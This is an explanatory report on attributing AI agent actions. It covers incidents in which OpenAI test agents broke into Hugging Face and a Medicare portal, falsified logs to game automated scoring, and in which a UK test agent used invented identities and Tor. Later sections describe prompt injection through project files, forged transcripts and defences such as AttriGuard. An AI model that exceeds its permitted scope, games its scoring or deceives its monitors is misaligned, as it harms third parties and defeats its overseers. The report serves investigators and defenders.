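An AI agent can leave data on a public website for another program to collect later, so investigators may have no continuous connection whose timing they can match. This happened in July 2026 during an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

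Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described the intruder as an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived environments. By then the company had removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and informed the police, but it didn't know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download and run.

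This remained unknown even though Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used AI agents to sort them, which it estimated took hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about attack commands from an attacker's, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines.

According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, its staff also traced the agents' actions one step back, to a machine that belonged to neither company. While stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and compared them with Hugging Face's own. They used both sets of logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

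The quality of the reconstruction depended on how the investigators searched. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. Several security tools also raised alerts during the attack, but nobody combined them early enough. Combining such signals did expose the intrusion, according to the July disclosure, though evidently late.

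The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI didn't know the agents had reached Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies discovered the connection.

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Nothing about the alert pointed to Hugging Face.
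2. The investigators traced the activity to one of OpenAI's tests and found an account at an outside service that the agents had used to store files.
3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion.
5. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

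Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the fourth step his favourite detail because OpenAI was trying to warn the victim when it learned that it was responsible.

The matching credentials were not conclusive, because two intruders can find the same leaked password. OpenAI's report treats them as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account and the server name made this much more likely. At that point, neither company could have made the link from its own records alone, because Hugging Face had a server name and a detailed list of actions, while OpenAI had the test the agents came from.

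OpenAI could perhaps have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its staff investigated related alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### What the operator's records added

Identifying OpenAI showed who had launched the agents, but the accounts they used at Hugging Face belonged to other people and services. It is harder to establish who requested the attack, because OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to solve problems in a test, and the staff describe the attack as unintended.

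The two companies' records also supported different accounts of why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face inferred from the logs it had recovered that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

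The second explanation has better evidence, because the transcripts include what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other before they acted. But METR and Redwood Research also found that the agents had put much effort into altering logs of their own actions to deceive the scoring system. An investigator therefore has to check an operator's transcripts against records the agents couldn't reach.

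For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public evidence would have been consistent with many different operators. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, it would have caused an international crisis. A government under pressure to respond then would have had thousands of logged actions to study but no reliable way to name the operator.

### The Medicare statistics portal

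An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government's systems didn't detect it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to find out why.

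OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing what its agents had done before the Hugging Face intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian, describes the government's response. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency responsible for the portal informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity service, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later.

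| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The victim detects the intrusion | By 13 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | Mid-August |
| OpenAI informs the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 23 September |

The Australian government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. For about the first eight weeks, neither OpenAI nor the victim had noticed it. For most of the remaining four, OpenAI knew whose agent was responsible but the victim didn't, so better tracing would not have shortened that part of the delay. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had meant to send a detailed account after completing its investigation, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

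The portal's logs would probably have been less useful than Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's email, the agent used no private account or password, so it left no account name to follow. An investigator who noticed the intrusion would have had to start with an address, the requests and their times.

The link to the operator came entirely from OpenAI's records, as did much of the early information about the damage. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI says the agent saw only combined health statistics and the names of internal files. The Australian Signals Directorate is examining the systems itself, which matters because an operator has an interest in how serious an incident appears.

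Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found such cases among its own tests. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. As with OpenAI, the operator told the public who was responsible.

### Watching from the operator's side

Tracing is much faster when the investigator controls the machine where the actions begin. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an evaluation in which an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's staff contained the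 incident within an hour.

Tor passes traffic through several computers, so a website receives only the address of the last one. The maintainer would have seen invented names. Using Tor would have hidden the agent from a victim, but it alerted the operator. The institute didn't need to trace anything back through Tor because its monitor was at the agent's end of the connection, on a system where the institute already knew which agent was running.

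An operator can do this only if it checks its records while the agent is still working. OpenAI controlled the starting point in both of its incidents, but took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to recognise its own agents, and about eight weeks in the Medicare case. Standards that let agents identify themselves to the services they contact could give the victim a name immediately, provided the agent uses its own identity and not a stolen one.

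All of these operators eventually came forward, so the incidents don't show how long a victim would need to identify a hostile operator. A criminal running the same agents would have had no reason to contact Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face would still have had the name of a server, the storage account and the logs from the machine in the middle, but it would have had to persuade the companies behind them to search their own records.

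## What changes when the program is an AI agent?

After tracing an action to a particular computer, investigators still have to work out whose idea it was. With ordinary software, the candidates are usually just the user, the program's makers, or an intruder. With an AI agent, they also include whoever wrote the material it reads, and the agent may hand parts of the job to other agents. It often does all of this under its user's account, so the logs show the same account name throughout.

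### One account for the agent and its user

People now commonly share their own credentials with agents so that the agents can reach their data and services, according to NIST's August 2026 post. Security staff have long warned against such sharing. An agent that runs locally under its user's account also acts under the user's identity, even if the user never shares a password.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) claims that when an agent acts with a person's credential, the action looks like that person's own in every downstream log. This is true of a cloud log that contains only Alice's key, but not necessarily of the laptop's process log, which may still show that the cloud tool descended from the agent.

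To use that evidence, an investigator has to know which processes are agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees run without approval, explains why one sign isn't enough. A connection to a model provider could come from a chat program that does nothing else on the machine, and behaviour such as starting shells isn't conclusive by itself either. A program that does both is probably an agent. Settings files and installation records can add evidence after the program has exited. But knowing that an agent was running doesn't show which of the day's edits it made.

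The same uncertainty affects finished work. *AgenTag* (2026) considers a developer who runs an agent locally and submits its code under a human account. It looks for the agent's habits in the code changes and their descriptions, but acknowledges that a user could make detection less accurate by telling the agent to write in a plain, human style.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives some idea of how common borrowed identities are. It reports an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran in January 2026. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals, who reported how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts.

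| Identity | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. The 31% is therefore the share of organisations where some agents act under a person's identity, and the share of agents that do so could be much higher or lower.

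*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance press release, puts that share at 68%, the survey's best-known figure. In the full results, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish the two "very clearly". The 68% are everyone else, presumably including people who chose a middling answer. Meanwhile, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. These results could both be true, since an organisation may be able to investigate one incident without being able to tell people and agents apart day to day. Both are respondents' own assessments. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

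### Instructions in a project file

A build script runs the commands its author wrote, whereas an AI agent chooses its commands as it runs, and its choices depend on text from many people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents usually follow.

1. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, collects the system's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, saved memories and descriptions of the available tools.
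2. It sends all this to the model as one body of text, called the context.
3. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a shell command.
4. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and chooses again, until the job is finished or the runtime reaches a limit.

If the agent reads Alice's project notes in step 4, its context will contain her colleague's words as well as hers. Pirch and colleagues examined four personal assistants, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a similar problem in command-line agents, where user requests, files and tool output can all lead to actions with the user's full authority because the agent has no separate identity or lower level of privilege.

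Prompt injection exploits this mixture. In the indirect form, which matters most here, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads for another purpose, such as a web page or an email. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible results into two groups. The agent may use a tool that the user's task didn't require, for example by sending money when the user asked for a summary of some emails. Or it may use the right tool with the wrong details, for example by publishing text the attacker chose when the user asked it to publish something. A list of permitted tools can stop some attacks of the first kind but not the second.

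The line about the "clean" option in Alice's project notes could have been written by a colleague giving honest advice or by a stranger setting a trap. The laptop's process log and the cloud provider's log could be identical in both cases. The stranger wouldn't need an account on the laptop or a stolen password, because Git would copy the file to the laptop and Alice's agent would already have the necessary permissions.

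This is a confused deputy problem, like the one with Hardy's compiler, but the request is harder to separate from the data. The compiler received the name of its output file separately from the program it was compiling, but an agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and the model has to distinguish between them.

Alice's words also affect who counts as the requester. If she had said "do whatever the notes say", she would have delegated the choice to anyone who could edit the notes. She only asked the agent to tidy the project, so the notes were information, but the agent treated one line in them as an instruction.

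### Sub-agents and tools

An agent can give part of its job to a sub-agent, a separate session of the model with its own instructions. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined how OpenClaw records this. The task the main agent writes appears in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user", the same label a person's message would have. An investigator who opened only that file could easily attribute to Alice words her agent wrote.

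The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the sub-agent and the ID of the new session, so an investigator with both files can correct the mistake. Another file lists sub-agents by task and time, but OpenClaw may delete an entry as soon as the work is done, or by default about an hour after creating it.

Even with both files, it may be hard to find where an idea came from. Suppose Alice's agent reads the notes and tells a sub-agent to "clean the project with the build script". The sub-agent, which has never seen the notes, receives a direct order with no sign that the order began as a line in a shared file.

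Tools can make an agent's actions harder to attribute. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. The program that provides a tool may already be running when the agent calls it, so, as with any other broker, its parent processes may not lead back to the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* also points out that a tool's description becomes part of the model's input and can contain instructions. The tool's maker can therefore influence actions that don't involve the tool.

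Agents may also have "skills", written guides to particular jobs. The model decides which tools to use as it works, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls in another context. According to Pirch and colleagues, people often mistake a skill for a fixed procedure. A list of the skills on Alice's laptop would show what advice the agent had available, but not what it did.

### Instructed, interpreted, autonomous or indeterminate

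Gruber and Hilgert tried to turn these records into evidence about responsibility. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. By comparing consecutive copies and reading the program's source code, they learned which files each kind of action created or changed.

They propose placing each action on a spectrum from a user's direct instruction to the agent's own initiative, with a further class for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The examples below apply their classes to Alice.

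| Class | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Alice types "delete the old bucket", and the agent deletes it | Her message and a matching tool call |
| Interpreted | She types "tidy the project", and the agent runs the clean option | Her message, the notes, any recorded reasoning and the tool call |
| Autonomous | The agent sets itself a nightly clean-up that nobody asked for | The schedule, its run history and the session in which the agent created it |
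| Indeterminate | The bucket is gone, but the transcript is missing | Too little remains to choose another class |

The session transcript is the most useful record for this. It contains the user's messages, whatever reasoning the model's provider returned, and each tool call with its result. If a request arrived through the messaging service Telegram, the transcript may also include the sender's name and account number. Investigators also need the agent's settings and memory files, because the same request can lead to different actions if the agent has different tools or memories.

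A scheduled job that runs at night without a recent message may look autonomous, but Alice may have asked for it a month earlier. The run history shows only that the job ran, so the investigator also has to find out how it got onto the schedule.

OpenClaw doesn't save the exact context that the model received at each step. Investigators can partly rebuild it from the files the agent read or edited, since the transcript includes those operations. But if Alice changed the notes in her own editor, the transcript won't contain her change. OpenClaw also deletes its daily runtime logs after 24 hours. Those logs may list the available tools, and a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript can expose tampering.

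An investigator might turn to the model's reasoning for the missing context, but several major providers return only a summary or an encrypted version of it. Gruber and Hilgert found one model's summaries informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. The transcript can also be forged. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three command-line agents and found that all of them loaded a forged record as a message from the user when a session resumed. A line labelled "user" is therefore weak evidence that Alice typed it if the agent, or another program running under her account, could have edited the file.

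Repeating the request may not answer the question either. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a list of tasks that it checks periodically. They controlled every condition they could, but its behaviour still varied.

Their classes also measure how independently the agent acted, not who influenced it. An agent that obeys an instruction that a stranger wrote in the notes has neither followed Alice's instruction nor acted purely on its own initiative. An investigator would have to record the source of the influence alongside the class.

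### Comparing induced and ordinary changes

If an agent's own records are incomplete, the operating system's might help, since the agent can't easily alter them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the files where an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings. These files are a hard case because the agent must update some of them in normal use, so a change isn't suspicious in itself.

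The researchers took 21 runs in which planted text had caused the agent to change one of these files. They paired each with a clean run on the same task and used kernel tracers and other monitoring tools to build a provenance graph of every run.

| What the graph established | Induced runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which file changed | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| That the agent or its descendants changed it | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
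| A path from a file the agent had read to the change, where the material came from a file | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In the other eight pairs, the material arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the graph had no file to include. The graphs showed the writer and the changed file every time, but none of the properties in the table distinguished induced changes from ordinary ones.

Better sensors would not have closed this gap, because a detector must classify two changes the same way if the account, file, type of operation and all other details it receives are the same. Chen and colleagues limit this conclusion to detectors without further information, such as the agent's current task or whether an update was due. They used a lightweight version of OpenClaw and only 21 pairs, so the results don't show how often other agents' changes would differ in ways a detector could use.

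In a wider comparison, the researchers ran several detectors on 55 runs with malicious changes and 60 ordinary runs. AIDE, a program that checks whether files have changed, flagged 52 of the malicious runs but also 32 of the ordinary ones. A small decision tree flagged only three ordinary runs, but it could assess just 23 of the malicious runs and caught 15 of those.

### Replaying a step with weaker instructions

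The remaining approach is to test the model directly. AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, tests what the agent would have done if the text it read had contained the same information but weaker instructions. This is more complicated than asking the agent why it acted, but they warn that a manipulated model can invent a legitimate-sounding reason.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
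2. Another language model rewrites the outside material. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report.
3. The agent's model receives the user's request, its own earlier actions exactly as they happened, and the rewritten material. It then proposes its next step again.
4. If the same call appears in the replay, AttriGuard lets the original go ahead. If the replay doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the original.
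5. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small, harmless differences from building up over a long job. The agent also keeps working from the original material, because the rewriting can remove details it needs.

The quantity behind the test is the "control effect" of the outside material on a call c:

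CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original material, and p₀(c) is the probability if the material could only inform it. Suppose Alice's agent would run the clean option with probability 0.8 after reading the original notes and 0.1 after reading them without their directive force. Using natural logarithms, the control effect is about 2.1, which suggests that the notes drove the choice. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, the effect would be only about 0.13. Commercial services don't usually provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard can't calculate the effect exactly and instead checks whether the call reappears.

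He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. With no defence, the most effective of four standard attacks succeeded in about 33% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With AttriGuard, all four attacks failed every time on each of the four models tested.

The researchers then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%). Its success rates against the other defences tested ranged from about 25% to 82%. A 0% result on fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. All four models were released in 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for newer models.

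| Average per task, under one of the standard attacks | Without AttriGuard | With AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 seconds | 32.4 seconds |
| Time, Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Text read by the agent's model, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,770 tokens | 45,419 tokens |

The extra time and tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) may be acceptable for a bank transfer, but less so for every file a coding agent opens. AttriGuard also makes more mistakes on long jobs. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's success rate without any attack fell by roughly 20%. Llama's choices varied so much between runs that AttriGuard blocked some legitimate calls.

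In Alice's case, AttriGuard would have tested the command that ran the build script, not the deletion inside the script. If the agent still proposed the clean option after reading the weakened notes, the command would pass and the script would delete the bucket. Passing the command would be reasonable, since tidying a project can include cleaning it, but it wouldn't show that Alice wanted to delete the bucket.

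The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user lets the material an agent reads decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The paper removes 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack involved only text and no tools. AttriGuard is also designed to run while the agent is working. Investigators who wanted to replay a step weeks later would need the context from that moment, which OpenClaw doesn't keep. Because the models' behavior varies so much, one replay would be weak evidence, so investigators would probably have to run the step many times and compare how often the action appeared.

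### Which controls need attribution?

Some controls fail if a system can't tell Alice from her agent. Others work without knowing who is behind each action, because they apply the same limits to both, or to everything in one place.

| Control | What someone must be able to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Letting Alice delete buckets but not her agent | Alice's requests and the agent's |
| Withdrawing only the agent's access | The agent's credentials and Alice's |
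| Deciding who should answer for a deletion | What Alice asked for and what other people's text induced |
| Confining the agent and everything it starts to a sandbox | Processes inside and outside the sandbox |
| Limiting the sandbox's network access | Permitted and forbidden destinations |
| Keeping backups that the agent can't alter | The backup system's account and the agent's |

If Alice and the agent use the same key, they can't have separate permissions, because the cloud provider can only apply the key's permissions. In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents said that the permissions of the person making the request usually determine an agent's access, while 18% said the agent's own permissions do. Using Alice's permissions stops the agent from doing anything she isn't allowed to do, but can't restrict it further.

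Revoking access has the same difficulty. If the agent misbehaves, Alice's employer can disable her key, but that also stops her work and any other program that uses the key. In the survey, 49% of organisations disable the identity an agent uses, 49% cancel its session tokens, and 42% shut down the environment in which it runs. A shutdown doesn't require the agent to have a separate identity, but it doesn't cancel copies of the key or jobs that the agent has scheduled elsewhere.

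Accountability needs the most information. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm with everyone's decisions in place, minus its probability with that party's decisions removed. Suppose the deletion had a probability of 0.8 as things stood, 0.1 without the line in the notes, and 0 without the delete command in the script. Then the colleague who wrote the notes contributed 0.7 and the script's author 0.8. These add up to 1.5, so they can't be used directly as shares of the blame.

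Hu et al. therefore count a contribution only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They then scale the results so that the shares add up to 1, including a share for institutions that could have prevented the harm but didn't. A colleague who wrote the notes when the bucket held only test data might have no share. The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody observes directly, and the paper presents them as a guide to what evidence to look for.

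An employer could avoid all this by holding Alice responsible for everything done under her account. That rule is easy to apply, but it would make her answer for a stranger's instructions. Only 6% of the organisations in Baron's survey said that responsibility for an agent's unintended action most often falls on the person who started the task.

### Limits that apply to everything in the sandbox

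Alice could run her agent in a container that holds the project folder but not her cloud key. The deletion would then fail whether it originated with her, the agent, a sub-agent or the notes, because nothing inside the container could authenticate to the storage service. NIST suggests this kind of tightly controlled container for agents that run locally. The limits must cover every way the agent can act outside the container. If it can send requests to an outside broker, such as the Docker daemon, the broker may carry out actions that the container is meant to prevent.

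The agent must also be unable to tamper with the rules. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text. *Five Primitives* calls checks inside an agent's process the most common approach and structurally the weakest.

Network limits are useful but coarse. If Alice's job includes uploading files to the cloud provider, the container must be able to reach the provider. A network rule that allows this can't distinguish an upload from a deletion, at least when the connection is encrypted. *Five Primitives* gives the example of a payments service, where a rule that lets an agent reach the service doesn't determine which payments the agent may make.

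Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with files. Three Linux controls blocked all six methods the researchers tried for changing an agent's memory file, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. A blanket limit works well for access that nobody needs from inside the sandbox, but if the agent needs the access for its job, somebody still has to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones.

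Backups don't require such a judgement when the agent acts. Chen and colleagues restored the agent's files after all eight kinds of damage they tested when the backups were under a different account. But someone had to choose which version to restore, and every successful restoration in their main test also lost a legitimate change made after the backup.

### What an approval proves

In Baron's survey, 53% of organisations used human approval or review for sensitive actions by agents. If the agent can't operate the approval screen or alter its records, an approval shows that someone with access to the screen accepted the request as displayed, but not that they understood the consequences.

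The prompt's wording matters for the same reason. If Alice had clicked "allow" on her agent's prompt "Run the build script with the clean option?", the record would be good evidence that she agreed to run the script, but poor evidence that she agreed to delete a bucket the prompt didn't mention.

Some approvals leave little record. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examined the records of GitHub, a service where developers share and review code. GitHub's audit log can mark an event as an agent's and link it to the agent's session. An approval is recorded only if the reviewer submits a formal review, and the log doesn't show whether that review was an endorsement or a comment. The record expires after 180 days, so an investigator who found a harmful change a year later couldn't use the log to learn who had reviewed it.

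Frequent requests make each approval less meaningful. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack on login systems in which a thief who has a password sends the owner repeated confirmation requests until the owner accepts one. Approvals given this way undermine the accountability they were meant to provide. NIST cites no figures on how often people approve agents' requests without reading them, but logged response times would give some indication, since forty approvals in two minutes are weak evidence that the person considered each request.

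NIST mentions an alternative called a "flight plan", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Alice would see fewer requests and could take more time over each. But she might approve the plan before the agent had read the notes, so her approval would be weak evidence that she wanted a step the agent later took because of them.

An agent can ask its user for information as well as permission. MCP calls this elicitation, and its documentation warns against using it for sensitive data. If Alice typed her cloud password into such a request, the agent could log in as her, and the cloud provider would record the login under her name.

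## Do separate accounts and credentials for agents solve the problem?

If Alice's agent had its own account and credentials, it wouldn't need her password, and a log could record the agent's name instead of hers. Service accounts already do this for other software. Microsoft is adding agent accounts to Windows, and cloud companies and standards bodies are working on identities that an agent can use over a network. An investigator who finds such an identity in a log can tell that an agent acted, but may still not know who asked it to.

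### Agent accounts in Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a test of Copilot Actions, an agent that operates a user's programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent and the programs it operates run under an agent account separate from the user's. This is a standard account, without administrator rights. The user can share files with it as she would with another person's account on the same machine.

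The agent works in an "agent workspace", a Windows session with its own desktop that runs alongside the user's session. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets the goal that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". If Windows achieves this, an investigator can tell the agent's edits from Alice's, so Alice can't blame the agent for edits she made herself.

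In the test version, if someone tries to shut down the computer while Copilot Actions is working, Windows may warn that somebody else is still using it. This is a known problem. The warning is confusing but accurate, because the agent has its own session, separate from the user's.

By default, an agent account can reach little of the user's home folder apart from six common folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In test versions from late 2025, the user can choose whether each agent may open these folders always, only after asking, or never. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the machine can open, and run any program installed for all users.

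Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says Windows will attribute all activity in the workspace to a distinct agent identity, which administrators will be able to track with the usual event log tools. Microsoft's principles for agents also call for a tamper-evident log that Windows can use to verify what an agent did. Such a log would help because an agent or another program can forge transcripts, but Microsoft presents it as an aim, not a finished feature.

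### Alice's deletion under an agent account

Suppose Alice's laptop runs Windows and her coding agent has an account called "alice-agent". The process-creation event for the cloud tool now contains the agent's account name and the ID of the agent's session, not the ID of the session Alice opened at 08:57.

| Evidence | Agent uses Alice's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the shell, script and cloud tool | alice | alice-agent |
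| Logon session | The one Alice opened at 08:57 | The agent's own |
| Cloud log, if the tool uses Alice's key | Alice's key | Alice's key |
| Cloud log, if the tool uses the agent's key | Not applicable | The agent's key |
| Whether the idea came from Alice or the notes | Not in the process log | Not in the process log |

The investigator can now tell the agent's commands from Alice's without following parent processes. A program that the build script leaves running in the background keeps the agent's account even after its parent exits. Document edits are also easier to attribute without a score like the one Security Risk Advisors proposed, because Word runs under the agent's account in the workspace.

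The separate account might even have saved the bucket. Alice's stored key is probably in a hidden folder that isn't one of the six. The tool, running as "alice-agent", would look in that account's home folder and find no key. Alice would then have to decide whether to give the agent a credential, and which one. If she gave it a copy of her own key, the provider's log would be the same as before.

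When someone else later runs code that an agent wrote, the process also won't run under the agent's account. Suppose the agent adds a delete command to the build script, and Alice runs the script the next morning. The process log will correctly record her account and shell. Only a record of who changed the script, such as a provenance graph or the project's version history, could link the deletion to the agent.

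### What Windows offered by late 2026

Agent accounts have so far reached few people. In late 2025 the agent workspace was a preview feature, off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on for the whole machine. In April 2026 Microsoft's administrator reference *Policy CSP WindowsAI* listed a setting that forces agent workspaces on or off, but only for preview versions of Windows.

Windows 11 26H2 began rolling out to the public on 29 September 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, the release added 35 policy settings for administrators, three of which concern agents.

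- "Configure Agent Connectors" turns connectors on or off. A connector is an MCP server through which an agent can reach an app or a system tool.
- "Agent Consent Duration" sets how long a user's consent to a capability lasts. It can be anything from one hour to 8,760 hours (a year), and the default is 720 hours (30 days).
- "Agent Connector Access Policy" lists which programs may connect to which MCP servers. If the administrator leaves it unset, the user's consent is enough.

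None of these settings gives an agent its own account. Consent that Alice gave on 1 October would still cover a job on 30 October that she hadn't thought of, under the default consent period.

A more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available in October, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). A developer or administrator specifies which files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of isolation that differ greatly in how much they help with attribution.

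With session isolation, the agent has its own account. Windows gives it either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing a company's accounts and sign-ins, and attributes all activity in the container to that identity. With process isolation, the agent's commands run in the user's environment but can reach only the files and network destinations that the policy allows. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that process isolation uses a Windows sandbox called AppContainer. A process in an AppContainer normally keeps the user's SID and gets an additional one for the sandbox, so a log with only account names would still list Alice.

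Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it responds quickly, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it. Alice would therefore probably get the kind of isolation that does less to distinguish her from her agent. For this case, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a label instead of a separate account. The agent runs in the user's session, and Windows can tag its processes and access tokens. The tag could work much like the Linux login UID, which survives changes of account. Like the login UID, it would be of little use if it disappeared whenever the agent asked a broker to start a program.

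In November 2026, the same page still described the next step in the future tense, saying that Entra "will help distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had left for later the identity controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Yet PCtipp's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz*, relaying Microsoft's announcement of the same event, lists the ability to trace which agent performed an action among Windows's built-in functions. Both reports can be right if tracing works for agents with their own accounts. It is too early to assume that it works for a coding agent in Alice's session.

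MXC can also record what an agent tried to do. Exame describes three modes: one blocks operations that the policy forbids, another blocks and records them, and the most permissive only records them. If the policy barred Alice's agent from reading her saved key, both recording modes would log the cloud tool's attempt to read it. That would be a useful warning, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere for actions the policy allowed.

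Companies that want to manage all this centrally have to wait a little longer. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) reviews the device management features that Microsoft announced in November. One feature finds unapproved agents on company computers and blocks those computers from accessing company data. Like nearly all the others, it was in preview, and Burgerhout advises against including private previews in a rollout plan.

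### Entra Agent ID

A cloud service doesn't receive the account name "alice-agent" from the laptop, so the agent needs an identity that the service can check. Microsoft offers Entra Agent ID, which adds the agent to the company's directory as a separate kind of identity. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, quotes a description of these identities as having a clear classification and richer metadata than other kinds. When a company creates an agent with some Microsoft tools, such as Copilot Studio, the agent may get one of these identities.

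An agent can use this identity to act on its own authority or on behalf of a signed-in user. To produce a nightly report that nobody is waiting for, the agent would normally use its own authority, so its token would identify only the agent. If Alice asks the agent to find a document, the agent can use her sign-in to get a token that identifies both of them, and the service can apply her permissions.

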